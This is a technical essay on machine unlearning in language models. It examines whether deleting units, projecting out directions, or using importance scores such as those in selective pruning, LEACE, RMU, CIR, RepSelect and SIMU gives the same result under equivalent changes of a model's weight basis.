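Models fine-tuned from a common base kept nearly all their slots, with 96.2% matching between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version and 100% in several pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The match was good enough to identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate and the closest sibling on 91.5%. Only 0.2% of the slots matched with Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining run.

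Slots can be useful even after a model's function changes. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter for sentiment classification on the mathematics model and moved it to the base model without realignment. Accuracy on the base model rose from 54.9% to 84.4%. Moving an adapter from the base model to the mathematics model raised accuracy only from 63.0% to 65.4%, so keeping the slots does not guarantee that an edit will transfer.

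A coordinate can also keep its slot without keeping its meaning, because it can be the best available match for its earlier version and still respond quite differently. For the pair with 96.2% retention, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.3.

Inheritance also does not show that training favors the stored axes over others. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so if an engineer rotated the parent first, its descendants would probably keep the rotated slots just as well. Common ancestry still gives a developer a reason to try the same list of coordinates on a fine-tuned model.

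Separate pretraining runs provide a stronger test, because their axes could agree only if training arrived at the same ones each time. Renumbering coordinates and flipping their signs are harmless, so Sweeney allowed for both and looked for coordinates that matched the same coordinate in the other model across several kinds of text. Only 28 of 896 coordinates (3.1%) did so for Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 10 of 2,048 (0.5%) for two TinyLlama models. These few matches do not seem to be accidents, because among the Qwen pairs with opposite signs, pushing the matched coordinates in opposite directions shifted the two models' output scores somewhat similarly (correlation 0.185).

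The rest of the space did not line up coordinate by coordinate. For the two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, Sweeney fitted several maps from one model's activations to the other's and tested them on new text. The best signed permutation had an R² of −0.722, which is worse than always predicting the average. A rotation reached 0.146, and an unrestricted regression reached 0.467. The models share information, but recovering much of it requires a map that mixes coordinates.

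One of Sweeney's results is more favourable to the idea that training fixes a basis. Averaging the weights of two models of about 10 million parameters, trained on the same data from different seeds, produced a model that performed poorly. Matching their coordinates with a signed permutation removed 75% of the peak excess loss along the path between them. So training may arrange some coordinates in similar ways when the data and architecture are the same, at least in very small models.

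### Can single coordinates be read?

The boldest claim comes from *Bag of Dims*, a paper by Nalagatla at Amazon Web Services, which argues that the sign of each residual coordinate carries meaning and its size carries confidence. Nalagatla fed four language models every token in their vocabularies, one at a time, and looked for coordinates whose signs separate categories such as animals or countries from everything else. Nalagatla measured this separation by AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores above a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 175 categories, the best single coordinate averaged between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the model. Counting votes from many coordinates raised the average to 0.975 to 0.993.

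In another test, Nalagatla replaced each coordinate in the final vector with 1 or -1, according to its sign. The model's original next token remained among the top five for 60% to 93% of prompts, compared with none when the signs were shuffled.

These results are weaker evidence for the stored basis than they appear. After a random rotation, a vector's coordinates look normally distributed, and such a vector has a cosine similarity of √(2/π), about 0.8, with the vector of its signs. The signs would therefore preserve much of the original direction in almost any basis. A vote over hundreds of coordinates may also detect a category whose direction is spread over all of them.

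Nalagatla's controls, which were untrained models and shuffled or random weights, show that training creates the structure, but not that the structure follows the stored axes. A trained model with a randomly rotated residual stream would test this, but Nalagatla did not include one. If single coordinates in the rotated model separated the categories just as well, the stored axes would have no advantage.

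The paper's own interventions are also evidence against deleting coordinates one at a time. Flipping the signs of all of a category's coordinates near the end of the model lowered the scores of that category's words by 5 to 24 points in most cases. Flipping the same number of random coordinates usually had a much smaller effect, though it sometimes lowered the scores by about 4 points. But flipping one coordinate or a small group did nothing, and an effect appeared only beyond about 200 to 500 coordinates. The coordinates assigned to a category also overlapped no more between distant layers than expected by chance. So even on Nalagatla's account, removing a single residual coordinate throughout the model would be a poor way to remove a category.

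In a 2026 forum post, Guda looks for privilege relative to the output vector of the token that the model predicts, such as "Paris", rather than in fixed coordinates. Guda reports that this vector lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most across prompts. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence of special structure. Because the output vector rotates with the residual stream, even special structure around it would not make any stored coordinate special.

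### From large coordinates to stored facts

Outliers show that some coordinates are unusual, but they don't show that facts lie along those coordinates. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 outlier coordinates make up only about 2% to 5% of the residual stream, yet a few extreme values can determine the kurtosis of the whole vector. It would help to measure the kurtosis of the remaining coordinates alone. If it were close to 3, there would be little sign that training had aligned the other 95% or more with the stored axes.

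An outlier coordinate may also be a poor target for unlearning. According to Park and colleagues, many quantization methods assume that the same coordinates are outliers at every position in a text. If a coordinate is about equally large on code and on general text, selective pruning would give it a score near 1 and usually would not delete it. Deleting it anyway might seriously damage the model, but that would show that the model depends on the coordinate for many purposes, not that the coordinate stores a particular fact.

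If a basis is special because of the optimizer, rotating the weights before release also removes it from the weight file. Developers have a practical reason to do this, because rotation can reduce the damage from rounding. When Park and colleagues rounded their Adam-trained model to 4 bits, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 14,475.51. Applying QuaRot, which rotates activations to spread out the outliers, reduced it to 16.62. The rotation helps because it removes the pattern that made the stored coordinates stand out.

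Anyone with a record of the rotation can undo it and use the old coordinates again. Without one, an engineer might search for axes that give the rotated activations high kurtosis. This could recover the directions of the largest outliers, but high kurtosis does not identify the original basis. For example, if all tokens share a large common component, the activations will have an extreme coordinate on any axis placed along it, whether or not training ever used that axis. If an engineer has to find the axes from the activations, the target is a direction in the residual stream, and the numbering in the weight file no longer matters.

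## The case for targeting directions and subspaces instead of units

If the axes of a linear layer are arbitrary, an unlearning method can try to define its target without them, for example as a direction. When an engineer rewrites activations z as Gz, a direction u becomes Gu, so "remove this direction" can mean the same thing in every equivalent weight file. The same holds for a subspace, which contains all the sums and multiples of a few directions.

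There is also an empirical reason to prefer directions. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried to make unlearning more selective by blanking out single coordinates. They found this too coarse, because one coordinate can help encode several things, only some of which matter for the unlearning task.

However, a direction alone does not specify an edit, and many methods specify the rest in a way that still depends on the basis.

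### A vector and its readout

Removing a direction u takes a second vector v, as deleting a unit of a linear layer did. This vector, the readout, gives the amount of u in an activation z as the number vᵀz, and the edit is

z → z − (vᵀz) u, with vᵀu = 1

The condition on v ensures that the edit maps u to zero. Many readouts satisfy the condition for a given u, and they give different values for how much of u other activations contain.

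The readout has to change with the basis too, but by a different rule. If u becomes Gu, then v must become G⁻ᵀv, the transpose of G⁻¹ applied to v, because

(G⁻ᵀv)ᵀ(Gz) = vᵀz

The amount removed, vᵀz, is then unchanged, and the edited activation is G(z − (vᵀz)u), the old result in the new basis.

The difference between the average activations on two datasets changes like u, while the weights of a linear classifier and the gradient of a loss with respect to the activations change like v. This distinction is easy to overlook because the two rules agree for rotations, where G⁻ᵀ equals G. Someone who trains a classifier to detect a topic and then subtracts the classifier's weight vector from the activations is using a readout as if it were a direction, so the edit will depend on the basis.

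### Orthogonal projection

The usual way to remove a direction u is orthogonal projection, which sets v = u/(uᵀu) so that vᵀu = 1. It moves each activation to the nearest point with no component along u. It needs no data beyond u, but "nearest" refers to Euclidean distance, which a change of basis can alter.

Take u = (1, 1) and an activation x = (1, 0). The readout is (0.5, 0.5), so x contains 0.5 of u, and the projection gives

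(1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

Now let G = diag(1, 2), which doubles the second coordinate. The direction becomes (1, 2), and x is still (1, 0). Orthogonal projection in this basis uses the readout (0.2, 0.4), so x contains only 0.2 of the direction, and the result is

(1, 0) − 0.2 × (1, 2) = (0.8, −0.4)

Halving the second coordinate maps this back to (0.8, −0.2) in the first basis, not (0.5, −0.5). The direction was transformed correctly, and the error comes from computing a new readout from it. Transforming the old readout instead, as G⁻ᵀv = (0.5, 0.25), gives 0.5 again, and the result maps back to (0.5, −0.5).

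In general, projecting in the new basis and mapping back is equivalent to using the readout GᵀGu, up to scale, in the old basis. This matches the original readout for every u only if GᵀG is a multiple of the identity, so G must be a rotation or a reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

Orthogonal projection is well defined in a residual stream whose normalization gains have been absorbed into the adjacent weights, because the architecture then allows only rotations and reflections of the basis, but it is not well defined for value coordinates, where any invertible change of basis G is possible.

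In feed-forward layers, targeting directions instead of units can make the dependence on the basis worse. Two hidden units in a ReLU block can be rescaled by diag(1, 2) without changing the block's output, provided the outgoing weights are rescaled to compensate. This does not change the effect of deleting either unit, but it does change the effect of projecting out a direction u that mixes the two, unless the component to remove is read out with a vector other than u.

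### Erasure from the data's covariance

The activations themselves can supply the readout. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, present LEAst-squares Concept Erasure, a method of this kind that removes a labelled concept, such as gender or part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. The goal is *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess, whichever convex loss is used. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation.

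Many linear edits make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least in mean square. For a concept with two classes, let δ be the difference between the class averages and Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations. The formula of Belrose and colleagues then reduces to

u = δ and v = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

with the edit applied to each activation's deviation from the overall average.

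Belrose and colleagues use a two-coordinate example to show how LEACE differs from orthogonal projection. The first coordinate, X₁, and the label, Z, are each 1 or −1 at random, independently of each other. The second coordinate is X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ is correlated with the label, so u = (0, 1). Orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero, which also discards the copy of X₁ inside it. LEACE's readout is (−1, 1), which gives X₂ − X₁ = Z, so it subtracts only the label and leaves X₁ in the second coordinate. Both edits remove all information about the label, but the mean squared change is 2 for orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning that it moves points along u at an angle other than 90 degrees to the surface on which they land.

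LEACE is equivariant under every invertible change of basis if Σ has full rank. After the change, δ becomes Gδ and Σ becomes GΣGᵀ. The new readout is proportional to

(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹Gδ = G⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹G⁻¹Gδ = G⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹δ

which is the old readout transformed by the correct rule. The scale factor δᵀΣ⁻¹δ does not change.

The same conclusion follows from a theorem in *LEACE*, which shows that one edit is the smallest whichever inner product defines the length of a change. Ordinary length in the new basis is ‖Gz‖ in the old basis, and ‖Gz‖ comes from one of these inner products. The smallest edit in the new basis must therefore be the old edit written in the new coordinates.

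If the activations vary only within a smaller subspace, Σ has no inverse and LEACE uses a pseudoinverse. Edits computed in different bases still agree on the data, but they may treat an input outside that subspace differently. Numerical fixes can also make the edit depend on the basis. Engineers often stabilise the inverse by adding a small multiple of the identity to Σ, but a change of basis G turns Σ into GΣGᵀ while the added term stays the same instead of becoming a multiple of GGᵀ. Belrose and colleagues found that at certain layers of some models, LEACE made activations grow until the computation failed. They blended it with an orthogonal projection just enough to stop the total variance from growing, which left the edit equivariant only under rotations and reflections.

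The choice of readout makes a large difference in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at the input of every layer in seven language models, using either LEACE or SAL, an older method that removes the same directions by orthogonal projection. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, whereas erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. LEACE raised the loss less than SAL in all seven models. SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the average activation, so the readout may not explain the whole gap.

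However, LEACE by itself is not an unlearning method, because unlearning has to treat the forget set and the retain set differently. In the two-fact layer from earlier, fact A has activations (1, 1) and fact B has (1, −1). If A and B are the two classes and are equally common, LEACE maps both to (1, 0). The layer then outputs p for both facts, as it would if unit 2 were deleted. No linear classifier can now distinguish A from B, which is what LEACE is designed to achieve, but B is damaged as much as A.

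### A pruning ratio for directions

Selective pruning ranks units by their activity on the forget set relative to the retain set. Directions can be ranked the same way. The derivation below does not come from a paper, and no experiment accompanies it.

Let S_f be the average of zzᵀ over the activations on the forget set, and S_r the same average on the retain set. With root mean square as the importance measure, and leaving out ε, the square of unit i's pruning score is entry (i, i) of S_f divided by entry (i, i) of S_r. Replacing the unit with an arbitrary readout v gives

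ρ(v) = (vᵀS_f v) / (vᵀS_r v)

which compares the mean square of vᵀz on the two sets. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the maximum is a solution of

S_f v = λ S_r v

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and λ is the value of the ratio at v. A layer with r coordinates has r independent solutions, which the engineer can rank by λ.

The direction to remove is u = S_r v, divided by vᵀS_r v so that vᵀu = 1. With this choice, the part that the edit removes is uncorrelated with what remains on the retain set (taking correlations around zero rather than the average):

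E_r[(vᵀz)(z − (vᵀz)u)] = S_r v − (vᵀS_r v)u = 0

The same is true on the forget set, because S_f v is a multiple of S_r v. The other solutions can be chosen so that their readouts are zero on u, so removing u leaves their readings unchanged.

To check the effect of a basis change, replace S_f with GS_fGᵀ, S_r with GS_rGᵀ and v with G⁻ᵀv:

(GS_fGᵀ)(G⁻ᵀv) = GS_f v = λGS_r v = λ(GS_rGᵀ)(G⁻ᵀv)

Under a change of basis G, the ratio λ stays the same, the readout transforms by its rule, and u = S_r v becomes Gu. Selection and removal are therefore equivariant under every invertible G, provided S_r has full rank and no other direction has the same λ. If directions tie, the engineer can remove the whole tied subspace. The engineer can write the edit into the weights by replacing the next matrix W_2 with W_2(I − uvᵀ).

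Suppose the forget set in the two-fact layer contains only A, and the retain set is 90% B and 10% A. As before, the two units tie with a ratio of 1. The readout v = (1, 1) gives 2 for A and 0 for B, so its mean square is 4 on the forget set and 0.4 on the retain set, a ratio of 10. Removing the corresponding direction, u = (0.5, 0.5), sends A to zero and leaves B unchanged. In the sheared version of the layer, where A is (2, 1) and B is (0, −1), the same procedure gives v = (1, 0) and u = (1, 0.5), up to scale, and again removes only A.

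The retain set includes some A because S_r would otherwise be singular. The readout (1, 1) would be zero on all the retain data, its ratio would be infinite, and the formula for u would give zero. A similar problem can arise with real data if the retain sample has fewer activations than the layer has coordinates. Some readout is then exactly zero on the whole sample merely because the sample is too small, so its enormous ratio is weak evidence about new text. A directional method therefore needs far more data to give a reliable ranking than a unit-based method, which needs only one number per dataset to score each unit. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a directional method needs at least 4,096 retained tokens, and in practice many more, since the tokens of a text are not independent.

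### Methods that steer further training

Most published methods that work with directions use them to guide further training rather than projecting them out of the finished model. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains a model to move its activations on forget-set tokens towards a fixed random vector while keeping those on retain-set tokens close to the original model's. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the target is cu, where c is a positive constant and u is a unit vector with each coordinate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

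Drawing the coordinates this way ties RMU to the stored basis, because every coordinate of u is positive and this limits the directions u can take. Before rescaling, the coordinates have a mean of 1/2 and a root mean square of 1/√3, so in high dimensions the cosine between u and (1, 1, …, 1) is close to √3/2, an angle of about 30 degrees. After a rotation, or even after flipping the signs of half the coordinates, RMU would center its targets on a different direction. Only reorderings leave the distribution of targets the same. Drawing the coordinates from a normal distribution would remove this dependence on rotations, and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* includes a variant that adds a random vector of that kind to the original activation.

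The dependence may matter little in practice, because RMU's target is meant to be meaningless. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU on other grounds, arguing that they perturb activations without regard to which features those activations encode.

CIR addresses the problem that many facts share features. Sondej and Yang computed the weight update that would make a Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding update for Madrid and Spain was 0.84, so most of the update was not specific to France. The update for one weight matrix is a sum, over tokens, of the gradient at the matrix's output times the activation at its input. Before multiplying them, CIR removes the common part of each by projecting out the average and the leading principal components, which are the perpendicular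 directions along which the vectors vary most. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, attacking each edited model by fine-tuning it on related facts that were not in the test. They report that CIR reduced accuracy after the attack over 30 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the best of the methods they compared, on both biology and computer security. The abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* in the NeurIPS listing gives 30 times for biology but 6 times for computer security. These ratios are large partly because none of the comparison methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point when held to CIR's limit of a 0.1% rise in loss on general text.

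*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) simplifies the procedure and tests it more widely. It accumulates the update for each feed-forward matrix over the whole forget set, shrinks the update's 512 largest components and applies the result once. Across three models and five datasets, it reduced the probability of the unwanted answers, measured after relearning, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods. For biology questions on Llama-3.1-8B, the probability after relearning was 3.8%, compared with 14.8% for one of the stronger alternatives and 16.8% with no unlearning. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.0% to 63.8%.

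Without the shrinking step, unlearning failed when damage to general text was kept within the allowed limit, so the choice of directions matters. Sondej and colleagues also found that a simulated attacker's fine-tuning concentrates on the leading directions, and that updates to the minor ones were harder to undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies a similar analysis to the vectors that feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream, and also emphasises the minor components.

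These results also show a weakness in choosing directions by a forget-to-retain ratio. In any basis, the ratio does not measure how much changing a direction would damage what the model should retain. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten leading components' share of the variance was 4.3 times as large on the forget set as on the retain set. For components 300 to 400, it was only 1.4 times as large. A rule that picked the components with the highest ratios would therefore start with those that RepSelect avoids. These components also carry much more of the retain set's variance than the smaller ones do, so changing them does more damage.

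CIR and RepSelect rely on principal components, which rotate with the basis but do not follow a general change of basis. This limitation applies where both methods operate, because rescaling a gain before a feed-forward block, or a coordinate between W_up and W_down, preserves the network's function but stretches the activations unevenly and so changes their principal components.

RepSelect has a version that avoids the problem in principle. Sondej and colleagues show that, under an approximation to the retain loss, the most efficient update is proportional to

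Σ_g⁻¹ ∇L Σ_a⁻¹

where ∇L is the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the weight matrix, and Σ_a and Σ_g are the retain-set covariances of the input activations and output gradients. If the inputs become Ga, the gradient becomes ∇L Gᵀ and Σ_a⁻¹ becomes G⁻ᵀΣ_a⁻¹G⁻¹. The matrices Gᵀ and G⁻ᵀ cancel, leaving the old update times G⁻¹, which is how the weights themselves change. The output side works in the same way, so at full rank this update is equivariant under every invertible change of basis. The software approximates it using only the leading singular directions of a gradient matrix, which again limits the guarantee to rotations and reflections. Sondej and colleagues recommend this variant on the strength of follow-up tests, but their main results come from the older one.

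### Dictionaries and parameter components

Other researchers first look for meaningful parts of a network, which an unlearning method can then target. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the autoencoder's training objective as a balance between reconstructing the activation accurately and using few features. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder holds the feature's direction. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses such features for unlearning by clamping them to chosen values.

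After a change of basis G, a trained autoencoder can still be used by applying G⁻¹ before its encoder and G after its decoder. Clamping a feature then has the same effect as before. A new autoencoder trained on the transformed activations may learn different features, because training normally minimizes squared reconstruction error, and only rotations and reflections preserve squared distances.

Sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same model even when its basis is fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and were trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Autoencoders with ReLU and a standard sparsity penalty were more consistent across seeds than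 those that keep a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. An unlearning method that clamps "feature 900" must therefore specify the autoencoder, much as one that deletes "unit 17" must specify the weight file.

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes the full list of weights as a sum,

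θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

where each P_c has as many entries as the model has weights and can span several layers. The aim is for only a few components to matter on any given input, so that removing the others leaves the output almost unchanged. To unlearn something, an engineer could subtract the components that the forget set needs and the retain set does not.

Once the weights θ have been decomposed into a sum of components P_c, removing a component has the same effect on the model's function in any basis. A fixed basis change G acts on the weights as a linear map T, so Tθ is the sum of the TP_c. Subtracting TP_c from the rewritten model gives T(θ − P_c), which computes the same function as θ − P_c. The requirement that inactive components can be removed safely doesn't depend on the basis either, because it refers only to the model's outputs. However, the search for components can still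 depend on the basis through its optimizer and its measure of simplicity.

The compute required was long the main obstacle to parameter decomposition. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call the original method impractical because it needs too much compute and is too sensitive to its settings. They tested their replacement on small models, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has since extended the approach to an entire language model.

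Unlearning can also be done without an internal target. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model's own classification of whether text concerns an unwanted concept to define how its output probabilities should change, then train a low-rank update to match. This goal is defined by the function the network computes, although the training may still depend on the basis.

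The table compares how these methods choose and define their targets. It leaves out any further dependence that comes from the optimizer.

| Target | Changes of basis that preserve it |
|---|---|
| single unit, once chosen | reordering, rescaling and changes of sign |
| given direction, orthogonal projection | rotations, reflections and overall scaling |
| LEACE without the fix for growing activations | any invertible matrix, at full rank |
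| direction with the highest forget-to-retain ratio | any invertible matrix, at full rank |
| RMU's random vector | reordering |
| common components in CIR and RepSelect | rotations and reflections |
| full-rank update behind RepSelect | any invertible matrix |
| feature of a fixed autoencoder, or a fixed parameter component | any invertible matrix, if the engineer transforms it too |
| feature of a retrained autoencoder | none reliably, since even the seed matters |

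### Does an invariant direction carry one fact?

Critics can object that none of this connects a direction to a piece of knowledge. Any u and v with vᵀu = 1 will follow a change of basis if the engineer transforms both. This is true even of a pair drawn at random, or of the axis of unit 17 in one particular file. A method can therefore be equivariant and still remove an arbitrary mixture of facts.

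In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues looked up which forget-set sentences activate a given component most. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading components responded to broad themes such as anthrax. The top three sentences for a component near the bottom of the list were two versions of a statement about a laboratory system for a rotavirus and one about a grass that spreads a maize virus. This direction is much more specific than the leading ones, but it still combines facts that have no obvious connection.

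Data can also fail to separate two pieces of knowledge. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably distinguish them without further assumptions. Overall averages can miss information that a direction carries. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for dangerous questions and −1 for harmless ones in biology, but the reverse in chemistry. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the dangerous and harmless ones have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing, although a classifier given the subject can predict the label perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore contrasts LEACE's global condition with a stricter one that must hold within each category of a task.

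Defenders of directions can reply that units have the same problem. Every unit is also a direction, so a search over directions includes all the units and can find a better target when the stored axes mix two facts, as in the two-fact layer. They can also argue that equivariance means two engineers with equivalent files and the same data will make the same edit, even though it does not show that the target is a single fact. If the edit removes a skill, the result is evidence about the model's function and does not depend on how the model was stored.

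This reply is sound, but it makes the choice of data more important, because a covariance-based direction changes when the forget or retain set changes, even if the model does not. An engineer can test whether this matters by selecting directions again on fresh samples from the same sources and checking whether the edited models behave alike.

The reply also leaves open whether directions work better than units in practice. CIR and RepSelect both outperform other training methods, but neither comparison includes selective pruning. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on earlier experiments, lists deleting neurons that are active on the forget task and inactive on retain tasks among the methods that did not hold up, but it gives no figures for them. One small comparison is more favourable to coordinates. When Sondej and Yang filtered the France update by blanking whole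 rows and columns instead of individual weights, the damage to a similar fact fell from 33% to 5% of the intended effect. Rows and columns correspond to coordinates, so a filter in the stored basis removed most of the damage in that example. Sondej and Yang still preferred principal components. A fair test would run RepSelect twice with the same data and budget, shrinking principal components in one run and an equal number of coordinates in the other.

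## Whether the scores that choose neurons survive a change of basis

Deleting a feed-forward unit usually removes the same function in every equivalent weight file, but the score used to choose units may rank that unit first in one file and last in another. An engineer would then delete different units from the two files and get models that behave differently, even though each deletion is well defined.

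Reordering units does not affect which ones the scores choose, but rescaling a unit's activation can. ReLU units, SwiGLU units and value coordinates can be rescaled without changing what the network computes, but GELU units cannot. Of the language models whose feed-forward units Pochinkov and Schoots pruned, this affects OPT, which uses ReLU, but not Galactica, Pythia or RoBERTa, which use GELU. Value coordinates also allow a full basis change, which mixes the coordinates.

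### Scores based on activations

Activation frequency, the share of inputs on which a unit is positive, stays the same when the unit is multiplied by a positive c. ReLU allows only positive factors, so rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change its score. A value coordinate or a SwiGLU unit can also be multiplied by a negative factor, which turns a frequency of 0.9 into 0.1 if the unit is never exactly zero.

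Rescaling a unit's activation by c multiplies its mean absolute value, root mean square and standard deviation by |c|. A ranking by any one of these alone therefore partly reflects arbitrary scales. Selective pruning avoids most of this problem by dividing a unit's mean absolute activation on the forget set by its mean on the retain set. For example, if the means are 0.6 and 0.2, rescaling by ten changes them to 6 and 2, but the ratio is still 3.

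The constant ε in the denominator spoils the cancellation. With ε = 0.1, the first score is 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the second is 6/2.1 = 2.86. In general, with m_f and m_r for the two means,

c m_f / (c m_r + ε) = m_f / (m_r + ε/c)

so multiplying a unit by c has the same effect as dividing ε by c for that unit alone. Suppose another unit has means of 0.5 and 0.2. It scores 1.67 and ranks below the first unit's 2, but after rescaling by ten it scores 2.38 and ranks above it.

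An engineer can choose c to give a unit any score between zero and its true ratio m_f/m_r. If all the units can be rescaled and all are active on both datasets, the engineer can produce any ranking by assigning scores below the smallest true ratio in the desired order. A small ε makes the ranking unlikely to change by accident. With ε = 0.001, the two scores in the first example are 2.985 and 2.9985, and halving the score of a unit with a retain mean of 0.2 would require c = 0.005. Ranking by m_f/(m_f + m_r) removes the problem. It gives the same order as the true ratio, needs no ε and is undefined only for a unit that is inactive on both datasets.

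None of these scores survives a full basis change. In the two-fact layer, a rotation alone turned two equal ratios into one very large ratio and one of zero.

### Scores based on gradients

The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. If an engineer doubles a weight and halves its partner in the next matrix, the doubled weight has to move twice as far to change the loss by the same amount, so its gradient is half as large. In general, multiplying a weight by c and dividing its partner by c divides the first weight's gradient by c.

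*SalUn* (2023), an unlearning method for image classification and generation, uses gradients to build a mask over individual weights rather than neurons. *WSS-CL* (2025) describes the aim of such methods as finding the most significant weights and updating them. Rescaling can change a mask that keeps weights with gradients above a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a weight with a gradient of 1.5 is in the mask, but if rescaling doubles the weight, its gradient halves to 0.75 and the weight drops out.

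Rescaling a weight θ by c divides its gradient g by c, so their product stays the same: cθ × (g/c) = θg. Taylor pruning methods use this product to compress networks. The product of a unit's activation and the gradient with respect to that activation is unchanged for the same reason, and several unlearning methods build on it.

*SIMU*, for example, sets a feed-forward unit's activation to m evenly spaced values between zero and its original value β, computes the gradient of the loss L on a forget-set answer at each value, and averages the gradients. The unit's score is β times this average, summed over the samples. The method selects units whose score exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest score in their layer. Rescaling multiplies β by c and divides each gradient by c, so the scores and the selected units stay the same.

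With many steps, the average approaches an integral, and for one sample the score becomes

β × (average gradient between 0 and β) = L(β) − L(0)

The score is the loss with the unit intact minus the loss with the unit set to zero. A unit that helps the model give the forget-set answer lowers the loss, so its score is negative, yet *SIMU* selects the units with the highest scores. The printed formula presumably needs a minus sign, or the log-probability of the answer in place of the loss.

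*SIMU* extends the detector in *DEPN* (2023) from masked language models to models that predict the next token. *DEPN* calls its score "privacy attribution". It tests on the Enron emails and reports that processing too many examples in one batch weakens the erasure.

A full basis change can still redistribute credit between units. If z is the activation vector and g is the gradient with respect to it, the total zᵀg stays the same because g changes by the rule for readouts, but the individual products zᵢgᵢ, which are the units' scores, can change. For z = (1, 1) and g = (1, 1), each unit scores 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both vectors are (√2, 0), so the first unit scores 2 and the second scores 0. If we instead apply a shear that adds 100 times the second activation to the first, the scores are 101 and −99.

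The diagonal Fisher score of a weight is the average of its squared gradient over individual examples, so multiplying the weight by c divides the score by c². Comparing the score on the forget set with the score on other data cancels this factor. Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster and colleagues used in 2023 to remove classes from vision transformers, is based on this comparison.

The word "diagonal" points to the weakness of the Fisher score under a full basis change. The complete Fisher matrix also records how the gradients of different weights vary together, and a rotation moves these entries onto the diagonal. Take two parameters with the Fisher matrix

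[1 0.9; 0.9 1]

The two parameters have equal diagonal scores. After a 45-degree rotation, the scores are 1.9 and 0.1, so one parameter seems 19 times as important as the other.

### Measuring the loss after deletion

The most direct way to score a unit is to delete it, run the model on the forget set and record the rise in loss. Where deletion is well defined, this score is the same in every equivalent weight file. But TinyLlama has 22 layers with 5,632 feed-forward units each, so scoring them all separately would take about 124,000 passes over the forget set. Activation times gradient is a first-order estimate of the same quantity that takes much less computation.

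For a value coordinate, the measured loss does change when the coordinates mix, but only because deleting the coordinate now removes something else.

The table shows how each score responds when c multiplies a unit or weight and the engineer compensates elsewhere.

| Score | Rescaling by c | Full basis change | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| activation frequency | same if c is positive | changes | option in selective pruning |
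| mean absolute activation | multiplied by \|c\| | changes | importance measure in selective pruning |
| forget-to-retain ratio | same only if ε = 0 | changes | selective pruning |
| size of the raw gradient | divided by \|c\| | changes | *SalUn* |
| weight times gradient | same | total stays, shares change | Taylor pruning |
| activation times gradient | same | total stays, shares change | *SIMU*, extending *DEPN* |
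| diagonal Fisher | divided by c²; a forget-to-other ratio stays the same | changes | selective synaptic dampening, as a ratio |
| measured loss after deletion | same | changes with the target | knowledge neurons |

A full basis change can also change the sixth row's total for *SIMU*'s score along a path, because setting one coordinate at a time follows different paths in different bases.

### Any ranking from one function

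Kim proves how badly raw gradients can fail. Consider a component made of two matrices, such as the query and key matrices of an attention head. Let a and b be the squared norms of the loss gradients with respect to the two matrices. A common importance score combines them as √(a + b). If an engineer divides the first matrix by c and multiplies the second by c, the score becomes

S(c) = √(a c² + b/c²)

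Its smallest value is √(2√(ab)). It has no upper limit, because one term grows without bound as c becomes very large or very small.

To produce a chosen ranking, the engineer picks a number T above every component's smallest possible score. The component that should come last gets a target score just above T, the next one gets a slightly higher target, and so on. The engineer can bring each component to its target by choosing its c, and none of these choices changes the model's function. The theorem requires at least two components that the engineer can rescale independently, and both gradients of every component must be nonzero.

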